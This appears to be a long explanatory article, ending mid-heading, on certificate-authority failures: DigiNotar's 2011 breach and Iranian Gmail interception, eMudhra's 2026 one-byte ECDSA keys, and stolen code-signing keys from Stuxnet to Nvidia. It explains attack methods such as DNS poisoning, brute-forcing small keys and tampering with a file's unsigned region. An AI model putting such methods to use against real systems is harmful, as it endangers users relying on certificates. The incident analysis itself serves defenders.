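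Fox-IT inferred this from DigiNotar's lists of revoked certificates, each of which needs the CA's signature. Logs on six of the eight servers showed that the software had produced signed lists automatically for 35 CAs, not counting those used only for testing. Their keys must therefore have been active without anyone inserting a card each time. With the keys active, the HSM would also sign an intruder's false certificates.

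DigiNotar presumably left the keys active so that customers did not have to wait and certificate revocation lists came out on time. That is a reasonable motive for a CA that issues certificates every day, but a poor one for a root, which signs very little. DigiNotar's own root was nevertheless among the CAs that generated these lists automatically.

The HSM could protect a CA when DigiNotar used it more carefully, as it did with the CA for shops' card payments. The intruder controlled that CA's server and had installed password-cracking tools on it. But DigiNotar said the smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout, and Fox-IT found no automatic signing on this CA. With the key inactive, the intruder could not have issued certificates from it. For the other CAs, DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed a card.

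The intruder apparently never extracted a private key from the hardware security module (HSM), since Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe no case of this. They could not confirm it from the HSM's logs, because the device kept them only briefly and erased them when switched off. The manufacturer recommends copying the logs to a separate server, which DigiNotar had not done. Some of the files that connected one CA server to the HSM had unusual dates from the night of July 2, so the intruder may have tried to use the device directly. However, the contents of those files matched the manufacturer's originals.

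The keys stayed in the HSM, so the intruder could no longer sign certificates after losing access to the servers. The last false certificates that Fox-IT could date were from July 20. The end of the signing did little to help DigiNotar, because it could not find all the certificates the intruder had already made.

### The false certificates

Fox-IT counted 446 false certificates in the logs of one server and 85 in those of another. The intruder made 283 of them on July 10, 124 on July 18 and 124 on July 20. The last batch came a day after DigiNotar discovered the intrusion. DigiNotar told Fox-IT that this batch duplicated the previous one and that new safeguards had kept the certificates from getting out.

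The names on the certificates included Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the Tor anonymity network, the CIA, Mossad and Britain's foreign intelligence service. One domain name translates roughly as "great cracker". Another 187 certificates appeared to belong to other CAs, with names such as "VeriSign Root CA". The ones Fox-IT recovered lacked the marking that lets a certificate's owner sign other certificates, so software that checks for this marking would have rejected any certificates the intruder signed with them.

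Fox-IT identified the 531 false certificates by their conspicuous names and could have missed one for an ordinary Dutch company, so the true number may be higher. It found no certificate for 198 of the log entries, and so had no serial numbers to revoke for them. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, 203 of them on the server with the missing certificates. Many of these serial numbers probably belong to the missing certificates, although software errors or abandoned requests could account for some.

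DigiNotar itself discovered the break-in through a routine test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the records in its office. The test had stopped working, and when staff restarted it on July 19, it showed certificates that nobody had ordered. According to Prins, DigiNotar revoked 128 that day and another 204 by July 27. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the break-in, and it had not told the browser makers. It had missed the Google certificate that someone was about to use in Iran. That certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file.

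### Interception in Iran

To use a false certificate, the attacker also had to divert people who typed a Google address to a different server, which could then present the certificate and pass the browser's check. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker most likely did this by poisoning the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Internet providers run servers that store recent answers for a limited time. By flooding such a server with forged answers, an attacker can get it to store a wrong address and give it to every customer who asks.

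Fox-IT considered two other methods. An attacker with equipment inside Iran's internet providers could have intercepted the traffic directly, or could have changed the directory at a high level. Direct interception should not have affected people who sent their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad, but some of them received the false certificate. A high-level change should have made the number of victims grow steadily. Instead, the number rose and fell sharply, as one would expect if forged answers kept expiring and the attacker kept renewing them. Fox-IT did not have enough information about Iran's networks to be sure.

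DigiNotar's status service recorded how many people the attack reached. Many browsers that received the false certificate sent its serial number to the service in an OCSP query. The service had no record of the certificate, but under the rules of the time it still answered "good", which meant only that the number was not on the revoked list. Between July 30 and August 29, it gave this answer 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses.

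The first three queries came within an hour on July 30, from an address that had also connected to DigiNotar's compromised web server, so they were probably a test. Large numbers of queries began on August 4. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) reports nearly two months of exposure, which is about right counting from the certificate's creation on July 10, but the evidence of mass interception covers about 25 days.

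The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people. A family or an office may share one address, and one person may use several over a month. The count omits users of Internet Explorer 6, an already old browser that did not send OCSP queries. It would also omit anyone whose query the attacker blocked. The estimate was possible only because of a privacy flaw that later became an argument against OCSP.

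About 95% of the queries came from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues give the same percentage for addresses in their summary, but elsewhere they mention only about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would make Iran's share about 98%. Prins had earlier put that share above 99%. The differences hardly matter, because a sample of the foreign addresses consisted mainly of Tor servers and other relays, which people in Iran may well have been using to hide their traffic.

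The attacker could have read people's email as it passed, or shown them a fake login page and collected their passwords. The attacker could also have copied a login cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in, and used it to open the person's Gmail account without a password. Prins warned that a cookie could remain valid for a long time and advised users in Iran to log out and change their passwords. With access to someone's email, the attacker could also have reset that person's Facebook or Twitter passwords. It is unknown how often any of this happened, because the queries show only that a browser received the certificate.

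The evidence that the intruder was in Iran is strong. On July 24 the intruder connected to DigiNotar's web server without the usual relay, exposing the address of a home or office internet line in Iran, and corrected the mistake five seconds later. The same address had checked the status of a false Yahoo certificate less than two hours after it was created. The case for government involvement is more circumstantial. The targets and the scale suggest state surveillance, but if the attacker did poison the directory, doing so would not have required the cooperation of Iran's internet providers.

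### How a Chrome user exposed the attack

On August 28 a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome had refused to open Gmail because of an invalid certificate. Others soon reported the same problem. The certificate would have passed every ordinary check, since it led to an accepted root and DigiNotar's status service reported it as good. But Chrome also had a short list of the CAs it accepted for Google's own sites, a technique known as certificate pinning, and DigiNotar was not on the list.

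Google said in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that this check had protected Chrome users. The check existed because Google made both the browser and the websites. It would not have helped with a false certificate for a site that Chrome had no list for. Other browsers lacked the check, and several Iranians who commented under Google's post complained that US sanctions prevented them from downloading Chrome or using Google's two-step login.

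The Dutch government's computer emergency team alerted DigiNotar on August 29. DigiNotar could not revoke the certificate in the usual way because its system had no record of the serial number. Instead, its staff created another certificate with the same number and revoked that one shortly after 7 p.m. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed its status service's rule so that the service returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from the office records.

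### Why altered logs discredited every certificate

This change dealt with certificates whose serial numbers were unknown. However, the intruder might also have made a copy of a legitimate certificate with the same name, serial number and dates but a different public key. Fox-IT thought the CA software probably allowed this. The status service checked only the serial number, so it would have reported the copy as good. Revoking that number would have invalidated the legitimate certificate too.

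For the same reason, DigiNotar could not keep the certificates it had issued before June 17. The intruder could have put any date on a false one. A customer knew its own certificate was genuine, but a visitor's browser could not reliably distinguish it from a forgery with the same details.

DigiNotar's logs could not rule this out, because its CA servers stored them on their own disks, where the intruder had full administrator rights and could edit or delete them. Fox-IT found more false certificates in the logs than in the CA databases, so the intruder had deleted database records. Logging on the server for government certificates had stopped for eight hours on July 2, and the main website CA's logs had a gap of more than six hours on July 11. The intruder might also have backed up a server's records, issued certificates and then restored the backup, which would have left no trace of those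 certificates.

Investigators could still use entries in such a log as evidence that something had happened, but they could not conclude from a missing entry that nothing had. The CA software signed its log entries so that staff could detect changes, and most files passed this test. Fox-IT was not sure that the test would reveal the deletion of an entire file, or show whether someone had switched off logging while the software kept issuing certificates.

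The government's certificates had the strongest case for leniency. Prins had found no proof that the intruder had issued any false ones, and the log files on their server passed the integrity test. But that server held two serial numbers that nobody could explain, and its CAs had been signing revocation lists automatically. Interior minister Donner told parliament on September 6 that even 2% uncertainty was enough for the government to treat the certificates as completely unreliable, according to the lower house's record of the debate (Tweede Kamer, 2011). Fox-IT's final report reached the same practical conclusion for every DigiNotar CA except the one for card payments.

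### Removal from the browsers

Mozilla had removed DigiNotar's root from Firefox by then. According to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), it did so because DigiNotar had failed to report the false certificates, nobody knew how many there were, and people had seen them in use. Some were for Mozilla's own website for browser extensions. US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011) records that Microsoft also removed DigiNotar's roots.

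Some readers of Mozilla's post asked why Comodo had not been treated the same way, and others suspected that it was too big to remove. Size probably played some part. In March, Mozilla had considered telling people to stop trusting Comodo, but worried that this would break a significant portion of the web. But Comodo could also list all nine false certificates, so Mozilla could block them individually. Mozilla could not have done this with DigiNotar, regardless of the CA's size.

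Mozilla at first made an exception for the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's root. The government had asked for this because it had concluded that DigiNotar issued them separately and that the intruder had not reached them. After an audit, the government withdrew that assessment, and Mozilla then dropped the exception.

Deleting a root was also not enough. If another CA had certified one of DigiNotar's keys, a browser could still follow the chain through that CA to a root it accepted. Mozilla (2011) explained in a September 6 advisory that it had therefore added DigiNotar's root and several intermediates to Firefox as certificates to reject.

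### The Dutch state takes over

The Dutch government depended on DigiNotar far more than the web did. DigiNotar's certificates secured DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to public services, as well as the tax service and the registration of vehicles and real estate. On August 30 VASCO had said this government business was "completely unaffected". IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts these early assurances with some sarcasm.

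Three days later, Fox-IT found that the intruder had reached the server for government certificates. Ministers wrote to parliament that the cabinet received unmistakable signs of this on Friday, September 2, and decided that it could no longer trust DigiNotar (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2011). The government took over DigiNotar's operations that night, after talks with VASCO. In an answer to parliamentary questions, it said that this allowed an orderly move to other certificates (Tweede Kamer, 2011).

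Revoking all the certificates at once would have cut off the services that relied on them, so the government kept its websites running while it looked for replacements. Security Management's *Geen zekerheid over veiligheid overheidssites* reported that Donner warned visitors they might see messages about unreliable sites and advised them to be careful. This advice was hard to follow because a warning could mean either that an agency had not yet replaced its certificate or that the site was fake.

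Microsoft's update, which would make Windows reject DigiNotar's certificates, put agencies under pressure to finish quickly. Some organizations manually blocked the update to gain time, according to a later ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer. This kept their systems working, but their computers would still accept forged certificates. According to the same letter, a few municipalities had problems with online services, and the bar association had gone back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper.

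DigiNotar also issued certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. OPTA, the telecommunications regulator, withdrew DigiNotar's permission to issue them from noon on September 14 (*Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener*, 2011). Notaries and bailiffs could keep using their existing signatures for another two weeks. According to a further letter to the Tweede Kamer, DigiNotar's remaining certificates of this type were revoked on September 28 because the regulator was unwilling to take responsibility for any false ones in circulation.

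The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that ministers maintained no serious disruption had occurred, although the introduction of a new on-board computer for taxis slipped by about six months. IEEE Spectrum's headline about a crash of e-government therefore seems too strong. Still, the disruption was limited partly because the government accepted some risk. When DigiNotar's operators revoked most of the other certificates on November 1, they left the tax service's certificates in place, and the service took additional precautions.

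Government auditors found that the Dutch government had been poorly prepared to replace a CA. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* reports that the government had relied on an accredited outside auditor to supervise the program. It had not analyzed the risks across the organizations involved and did not have a good overview of how many certificates were in use or what they were for. Without that overview, agencies had to find their certificates before they could replace them, and by September 2011 those certificates were already suspect.

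### Bankruptcy

VASCO, which sold login technology, had announced its purchase of DigiNotar only in January 2011, saying the acquisition would give it a strong position in electronic government (VASCO, 2011). On August 30 it still expected the impact of the break-in to be "minimal" because website certificates were a tiny part of DigiNotar's business. This might have been right if DigiNotar had kept its website CAs separate from the rest. But the intruder had reached them all through the same Windows domain, and the government and the regulator soon stopped trusting the more valuable services as well.

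DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on September 19, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day. VASCO (2011) assured customers that the incident did not affect its own login products and said it did not plan to return to the CA business in the near future. VASCO later estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, excluding any claims that others might bring against it (VASCO, 2011).

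## eMudhra, 2026: certificate keys that anyone could calculate

eMudhra, a digital-identity company in Bengaluru, ran one of the few Indian certificate authorities (CAs) that the major browsers accepted. On October 17, 2026, a researcher using the name Wayne told the company and the browser makers that the private keys of eight of its intermediate CAs were compromised. Wayne had not broken into anything. Each key was a whole number below 256, and anyone could calculate it from a certificate that eMudhra had published.

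As proof, Wayne signed a message beginning "We have a problem here" with each of the eight keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) provides the signatures, which anyone can check against the certificates. Hanno (2026) wrote in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that keys able to issue trusted website certificates had never before been fully compromised. Even DigiNotar's intruder apparently never copied a key.

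### A rehearsal that shortened the keys

eMudhra explained the cause in a report that it posted to Mozilla's bug tracker in November. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) describes it in detail. The error occurred on April 30, 2025, at a key ceremony, the formal session in which a CA creates its keys. Staff generated 16 keys that day in hardware security modules (HSMs) made by Utimaco. Eight were for RSA and eight were for ECDSA, a newer signature algorithm based on elliptic curves.

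eMudhra planned to move the keys to its sites in the United States and the European Union, which used HSMs from another maker, Crypto4A. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes an employee explaining that some customers had data-sovereignty requirements, which oblige a supplier to keep certain data in a particular region. HSMs from different makers can exchange keys only in limited ways, so eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script to wrap each key (encrypt it for transport) and unwrap it on arrival.

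They rehearsed the transfer at the ceremony. As an approved exception, they switched off the HSM's FIPS mode, which restricts the device to operations that meet a US government standard. The script wrapped each new key, unwrapped it and put it back in the HSM. It then read the private key into the ceremony computer's memory and rebuilt the key from that copy. For the ECDSA keys, one line of the script kept only the first of the private key's 48 bytes. This mistake is easy to make in Python, where adding "[0]" after the name of a byte string returns only its first byte.

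The HSM now held two keys for each of these CAs, one sound and one a single byte long, with identical or nearly identical labels. Staff used the weak key in each certificate request, and eMudhra signed the resulting certificate with its root key. Staff also sent the weak keys to Sectigo (formerly Comodo), which certified them under one of its roots in May 2025. Software that accepted Sectigo's root would therefore accept the weak keys even if it had never included eMudhra's root.

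Hochstein finds it ironic that the fault came from a test that served a requirement customers had imposed for security. Hochstein is right that extra requirements add complexity. eMudhra could still have met this one safely by comparing the public key in each certificate request with the one the HSM had first generated, but nobody made that comparison.

### Finding a key by counting

The weak keys use a standard elliptic curve called P-384. The private key is a number d, and the public key is a point on the curve:

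public key = d × G

G is a fixed point that everyone uses, and d × G means adding d copies of G together, using a rule that takes the coordinates of two points and produces those of a third. Each coordinate can have up to 116 digits and looks random even when d is small, so the public key for d = 4 looks much like any other.

The owner of a sound key can calculate the public key from d without performing all d additions. Doubling G gives 2 × G, doubling that gives 4 × G, and so on, so a computer can reach any 384-bit multiple with fewer than 800 doublings and additions. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to calculate d from the public key. There are roughly 2³⁸⁴ possible values of d, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. The best general methods known take about the square root of that number of steps, which is 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and far beyond any computer.

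When d fits in one byte, an attacker can find it by computing G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, up to at most 255 × G, until a point matches the one in the certificate. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, did this on a laptop and recovered all eight keys in under a second. The six for website certificates were 4, 56, 115, 155, 156 and 230, and the two for code signing were 66 and 237.

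These values also support eMudhra's explanation, because they are scattered between 0 and 255, as the first bytes of eight random keys should be. A broken random number generator could produce a similar set, but the script's error explains why every key was exactly one byte long.

### Why signatures, automated checks and audits missed it

A signature made with a weak private key such as d = 4 passes the usual check, because the check establishes only that the signer's private key matches the public key. Linting software, which examines certificates for errors, also found no problem. Helme points out that the public key was a valid point on the right curve in the right format, and that the only way to discover the weakness was to try small values of d.

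The script would probably have failed visibly if one of the first bytes had been zero, because zero times G is not a usable public key. With eight random keys, the chance of that was about 3%. The fault caused invalid signatures on some revocation lists in June 2025, but eMudhra corrected them without finding the weak keys.

The certificates also went through two cycles of WebTrust, the audit scheme that many CAs use to qualify for trust stores. An auditor of a key ceremony typically reviews the plan and scripts, then tests the controls that protect the keys, to get reasonable assurance that management has described its procedures fairly. eMudhra had approved the exception to its usual ceremony in advance and used proper HSMs, so a reviewer comparing the event with the paperwork may well have been satisfied. A careful reading of the Python code could have revealed the faulty line, and trying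 255 values would have been easier. Auditors evidently did not test for this failure, which no CA was known to have had.

Hanno, who develops badkeys, a tool for finding insecure public keys, nearly found the problem eleven months before Wayne reported it. In November 2025, Theo Buehler suggested on the project's issue tracker that badkeys should look for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Hanno wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16, and he was already regularly scanning the certificates in a public database of CAs. Those scans would have exposed the key with private value 4 if the tool's blocklist had included the script's output.

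Hanno held off to look for a more general method. A specialist recommended Pollard's kangaroo algorithm, which can find a key within a range of N values in roughly √N steps, so it can cover far more values than a list. It was harder to program, and other work took priority. The simple list would have needed some luck, because eight random bytes include a value from 1 to 16 only about 40% of the time. Wayne eventually found the keys with a different tool. Many people have since searched for others like them, and as of December 3 Hanno knew of none in real use.

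### Eight sound keys that eMudhra also had to give up

On November 7 eMudhra revoked eight more intermediate CAs, which it had earlier called unaffected. These eight had the RSA keys from the same ceremony. The script had not shortened those keys, and nobody has found a mathematical weakness in them.

But the script had read these keys out of the HSM too. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers, and anyone who learns one of them can calculate the rest of the key. According to The Hacker News, one of the primes and other secret parts of the key had been in the ceremony computer's memory. eMudhra's rules for moving keys into and out of an HSM were supposed to prevent uncontrolled copies. The company conceded that it "cannot positively demonstrate" that it had followed them, because the computer's logs and files were not reliable enough to show what had happened to the key material.

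The chance that someone copied an RSA key from that computer may be small. But a CA uses an HSM partly to assure outsiders that no copy exists, and eMudhra could no longer give that assurance. Revocation caused limited disruption by then, since the company's list shows only 195 certificates from these CAs, 29 of them for its own domains.

eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as its reason for revoking the RSA CAs. For the first eight, it had used the code for a compromised CA. Participants in the discussion on Mozilla's tracker asked why it had not cited key compromise this time. eMudhra had no evidence of theft, but the code it chose gives no hint of the actual concern.

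### What Certificate Transparency showed

Certificate Transparency (CT) provides the best evidence about whether anyone exploited the weak website keys. Google engineers developed it after failures such as DigiNotar's. Jxck (2026) writes in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that its purpose is to let website owners watch for certificates that CAs issue without their knowledge.

A CA normally sends each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within a day. Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency reject a certificate without these timestamps. An attacker who wants those browsers to accept a false certificate therefore has to let it appear in public, where the domain's owner can find it and ask the CA to revoke it.

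The logs are useful only if their operators cannot delete an entry unnoticed. To make deletions detectable, the operator computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each certificate. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it signs and publishes. A change to any old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who kept an earlier one could show that the log had been altered. Proving that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

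CT would not have stopped someone from forging a certificate with a weak eMudhra key. The forger could have submitted it to the logs and received valid timestamps, and browsers would have accepted it until someone noticed. But the logs contained no certificates from the six website CAs, so *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* concludes that attackers could not have used the keys against Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari, which all enforce CT. The CT logs are much better evidence than a CA's own assurance because they do not depend on eMudhra's records, whereas DigiNotar's investigators had only logs that the intruder could edit.

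The empty logs do not rule out misuse of the two code-signing CAs, because CT does not cover signatures on software. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that an attacker could make malicious programs appear to come from a trusted publisher. The logs also do not rule out attacks on programs that do not require CT timestamps. Someone could have forged a certificate, shown it to one company's server and never logged it.

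A separate case in October 2026 involved CAs whose keys were sound. Google reported that attackers had hijacked country-code domains, which are internet names with a national ending such as .uk, and obtained counterfeit certificates. Before issuing a certificate, a CA commonly asks the applicant to put a particular value in the domain's records or on its website, and an attacker who controls the records can do this as easily as the owner. Neither an HSM nor a test for weak keys would have helped, because the attackers had compromised the records that the CAs checked. CT can still expose such a certificate, because the CA logs it like any other and the domain's owner can see that someone else ordered it.

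### Browsers first, other software later

Chrome and Firefox blocked the weak keys within hours of Wayne's report on October 17. eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day, Apple blocked them on October 19, and Microsoft blocked them on October 20. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's update identified the public keys themselves, so it covered every certificate that contained them, including Sectigo's. Users did not have to restart the browser.

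Programs other than browsers had much less protection. Helme lists curl, git, Python, Java and most other software that makes encrypted connections without a browser. By default, these programs accept any certificate that leads to a root in a file on the computer, and check neither revocation nor CT. eMudhra's revocation therefore did not protect them, and either the programs or their lists of roots had to be updated.

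An attacker would still have had to intercept the connection, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network or a router. They could then have done something worse than steal a password, by impersonating the source of a download and running their own program on the machine that requested it. Many developers install tools by downloading a script and running it immediately, with only the encrypted connection to show that it is genuine. The automated systems that companies use to build software also download components from the internet, and they often hold passwords and signing keys.

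The maintainers of other trust stores learned of Wayne's discovery on October 19, a day before it became public. Within days, many had responded, with fixes for Node.js, Python's main certificate package and several versions of Linux. The maintainers of Go, a programming language common in cloud software, changed its certificate check to reject any chain containing one of the eight keys. According to Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026), Go has its own checking code and sometimes uses old lists of roots. Since that code becomes part of each program written in Go, developers also had to rebuild and redistribute their programs.

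As with DigiNotar, removing the root was not enough, because Sectigo had certified the weak keys too. The website that announced the compromise offers a separate test for each route. Apple blocked the keys on its devices on October 19, but anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) records that Apple did not fix git, curl and other command-line tools built into macOS until November 9. For those three weeks, a Mac could reject a forged certificate in Safari but still accept it in the command-line tools.

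Some products will remain exposed for longer. In *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026), Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype said that most organizations have no inventory of the trust stores embedded in their software and devices. The weak intermediates were due to expire in April 2040, so an old device that ignores revocation could accept forgeries for another 13 years.

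There is no known case of misuse. CERT-In had seen none by October 21, and Cisco Talos reported the same that day. eMudhra also said there had been no compromise or data breach. The CT logs make these reports convincing for browsers, but the reports are weak evidence for everything else, because a forger would not have needed to touch eMudhra's systems and the victim's software would have treated the false certificate as normal.

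### eMudhra leaves the business

eMudhra (2026) announced on October 22 that it would voluntarily withdraw from the global website-certificate business. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed the cost of compliance and data sovereignty, competition from large CAs that charge nothing, and attention on social media that was "out of proportion" to the size of the business. The unit brought in only 1% of revenue. But Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reports that the company's shares fell 40% in the two days after the disclosure. Investors evidently feared for its other services, which include digital signatures.

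The commercial reasons may be genuine, but the company had little choice. Mozilla had already removed the root above the weak website CAs, and Google was about to do the same and was reviewing G1, eMudhra's other root in Chrome. In November the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* said that eMudhra had still not answered questions about how it handled keys convincingly enough to rule out a wider risk.

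Chrome continued to accept G1's existing certificates but rejected those whose earliest CT timestamp was after November 16. Someone else's log signs that timestamp, so a CA cannot backdate it as it could the date in the certificate itself. Browser makers had no such evidence in DigiNotar's case. Mozilla set the same cutoff for Firefox, while Microsoft scheduled G1's removal from Edge for November 16.

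The weak CAs had issued no certificates to customers, so blocking them disrupted nobody. The later steps affected some websites. Mozilla's tracker entry for the incident, *eMudhra*, is linked to complaints that two Indian government sites would not load, including the national portal for registering small businesses. eMudhra promised to help customers move to other CAs and to keep its revocation services running until every certificate had expired or been replaced.

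Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported on October 21 that the Indian government had ordered an investigation. The electronics ministry also accused some social media accounts of fear mongering, although CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, was warning of stolen passwords and financial fraud. By October 30 eMudhra had hired the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). KPMG's findings were not public by early December, so the detailed explanation of the faulty script still comes from eMudhra, which wrote the script.

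## Stolen code-signing certificates, from Stuxnet to the DigiCert incident of 2026

Two of the eight weak eMudhra keys could have been used to issue certificates for software publishers instead of websites. Criminals have long wanted these code-signing certificates because Windows and many security products treat signed programs more leniently. Most known thefts affected a single publisher, but in April 2026 intruders at the certificate authority (CA) DigiCert obtained certificates in the names of many publishers.

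### What a signature on a program proves

To sign a program, the publisher uses a private key to sign a hash of the file, then attaches the signature and a certificate from a CA. If Windows finds both valid, the file has not changed since someone with that key signed it, and Windows can show the name on the certificate.

The checks don't show that the program is safe, or that whoever signed it was entitled to use the key. Under the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and software makers agree on standards, a code-signing certificate identifies only the publisher, not a particular program. One key can therefore sign any number of programs, and the CA normally sees none of them. The signature is also valid if an intruder added malicious code before the publisher signed the program, as happened at SolarWinds in 2020.

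A valid signature doesn't even guarantee that the whole file is unchanged. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the signature, since the signature doesn't exist yet when the hash is computed. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* describes attackers who used this area to make ScreenConnect, a genuine remote-support program, connect to their own server without invalidating its maker's signature. They offered it on a fake website as a desktop app from the company River Financial.

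A genuine program may also load a malicious component. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) analyzes a fake advertising contract that was a renamed copy of Microsoft Word. When the victim opened it, Word loaded a malicious library from the same folder. The library had its own valid signature, in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

Windows relies most heavily on signatures for drivers, which control hardware and run with very high privileges. Its 64-bit versions normally refuse to load an unsigned driver. For downloaded programs, a filter called SmartScreen warns users when there is little evidence that a file is trustworthy. A signature from an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which a CA issues after checking the applicant more thoroughly, used to prevent these warnings entirely. *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Expel,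 says that Microsoft now gives certificates less automatic trust and relies on the reputation a file builds over time.

### Timestamps and the choice of a revocation date

People often keep using a program after its publisher's certificate has expired. To keep the signature valid, the publisher can ask a timestamping service to sign a statement of when the signature existed. Windows then asks whether the certificate was valid at that time, not whether it is valid today. For a certificate that runs from time a to time b, it accepts a signature timestamped at t if

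a ≤ t ≤ b,

even many years after b. When a CA revokes the certificate, it can set a date r from which the revocation applies. The signature must then also satisfy t < r.

Suppose a thief copies a publisher's key in March and uses it to sign malware in April. The publisher signs an update in May and discovers the theft in June. If the CA revokes the certificate from June, the malware's signature stays valid indefinitely. If it revokes from the start of April, that signature becomes invalid, but so does the one on the May update, which the publisher must sign and distribute again. The CA can choose the earlier date with confidence only if it knows when the thief first used the key.

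### Realtek and JMicron: the keys behind Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* reported about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. The earliest known version, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. On January 25, 2010, someone signed a Stuxnet driver with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a large Taiwanese hardware maker.

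Stuxnet used one driver to hide its files on USB sticks and another to insert its code into running processes. CISA's *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software (Update C)* notes that Windows installed the drivers without a warning, although Realtek's certificate had expired in June. A timestamp from January would have kept the signatures valid after the certificate expired.

A Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm on June 17, and the CA VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, 172 days after the signing. The next day the security firm ESET found a similar driver signed with the certificate of another Taiwanese company, JMicron. VeriSign revoked that certificate within five days.

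At first ESET did not know whether someone had stolen JMicron's certificate or obtained a new one by posing as the company. JMicron had used the same certificate to sign its own drivers, so ESET concluded that the attackers must have had the company's real key (Goretsky, 2010, *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568*).

It remains unclear where either company kept its key or how the attackers got it. Both had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park. Symantec's dossier suggests that someone may have entered both buildings, but calls this speculation. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, considered an insider and password-stealing malware as possible explanations. The shared location is suggestive, but many hardware makers have offices in that park.

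Before the revocation, Securelist had written that revoking Realtek's certificate wasn't feasible because a huge amount of the company's software would stop working. It later told users that Realtek's existing drivers would still work. But Stuxnet's drivers would also load without a warning, so revocation only stopped the thieves from signing more drivers.

VeriSign could hardly have invalidated the old signatures without harming legitimate users. Securelist reported 124 known clean programs signed with JMicron's certificate alone, while Kaspersky's customers had encountered the malicious driver just twice. Two detections are a poor measure of the danger, since the worm's creators were targeting a few particular sites. But given those numbers, a CA that had to consider everyone else's computers would have seen far more harm in invalidating the signatures than in leaving them valid.

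### Adobe, Bit9 and Nvidia

Adobe announced in September 2012 that intruders had used its code-signing key to sign two malicious programs. One extracted password hashes from Windows, and the other was a filter for web servers. Adobe kept the key in a hardware security module (HSM) and said that nobody had extracted it. The intruders had taken over a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs, which had permission to request signatures. Access to that server was enough to sign the programs, just as access to the CA servers had been enough for DigiNotar's intruder to issue certificates.

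On October 4 Adobe had the certificate revoked for everything signed after July 10, which was about two weeks before the malicious files were signed. Adobe programs signed earlier continued to work, but the company had to re-sign newer ones and send out updates. It also shut down its signing system and set up a temporary one in which a person checked each file before it was signed. Manual checks address the weakness directly, but they would be slow for a company that signs many files a day.

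The theft at Bit9, announced in February 2013, was more dangerous for customers than its size suggests because of how the company's security product worked. The product blocked every program except those on a list of trusted ones, and it trusted Bit9's own signature. Intruders reached a virtual machine that held one of Bit9's signing keys and used the key to sign about 30 malicious files, which the product would then allow to run. Bit9 said three customers were affected.

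The company admitted that it had failed to install its own product on some of its computers, including those involved in the breach. It revoked the certificate and prepared an update that made the product block malware signed with it. Customers needed the update because the product itself determined which software was trusted.

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and published data that included two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. But to keep old hardware working, Windows still accepted certain drivers signed with certificates issued before July 29, 2015, even if they were signed after the certificate expired. Within days, other attackers were signing malware and hacking tools with Nvidia's keys.

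Revocation was awkward here too, because blocking the old certificates could also have stopped genuine Nvidia drivers. Microsoft instead pointed administrators to Windows policies that control which Nvidia drivers may load. These policies helped organizations that had staff to configure them, but home users could not be expected to do so.

### How intruders collected DigiCert's customers' certificates

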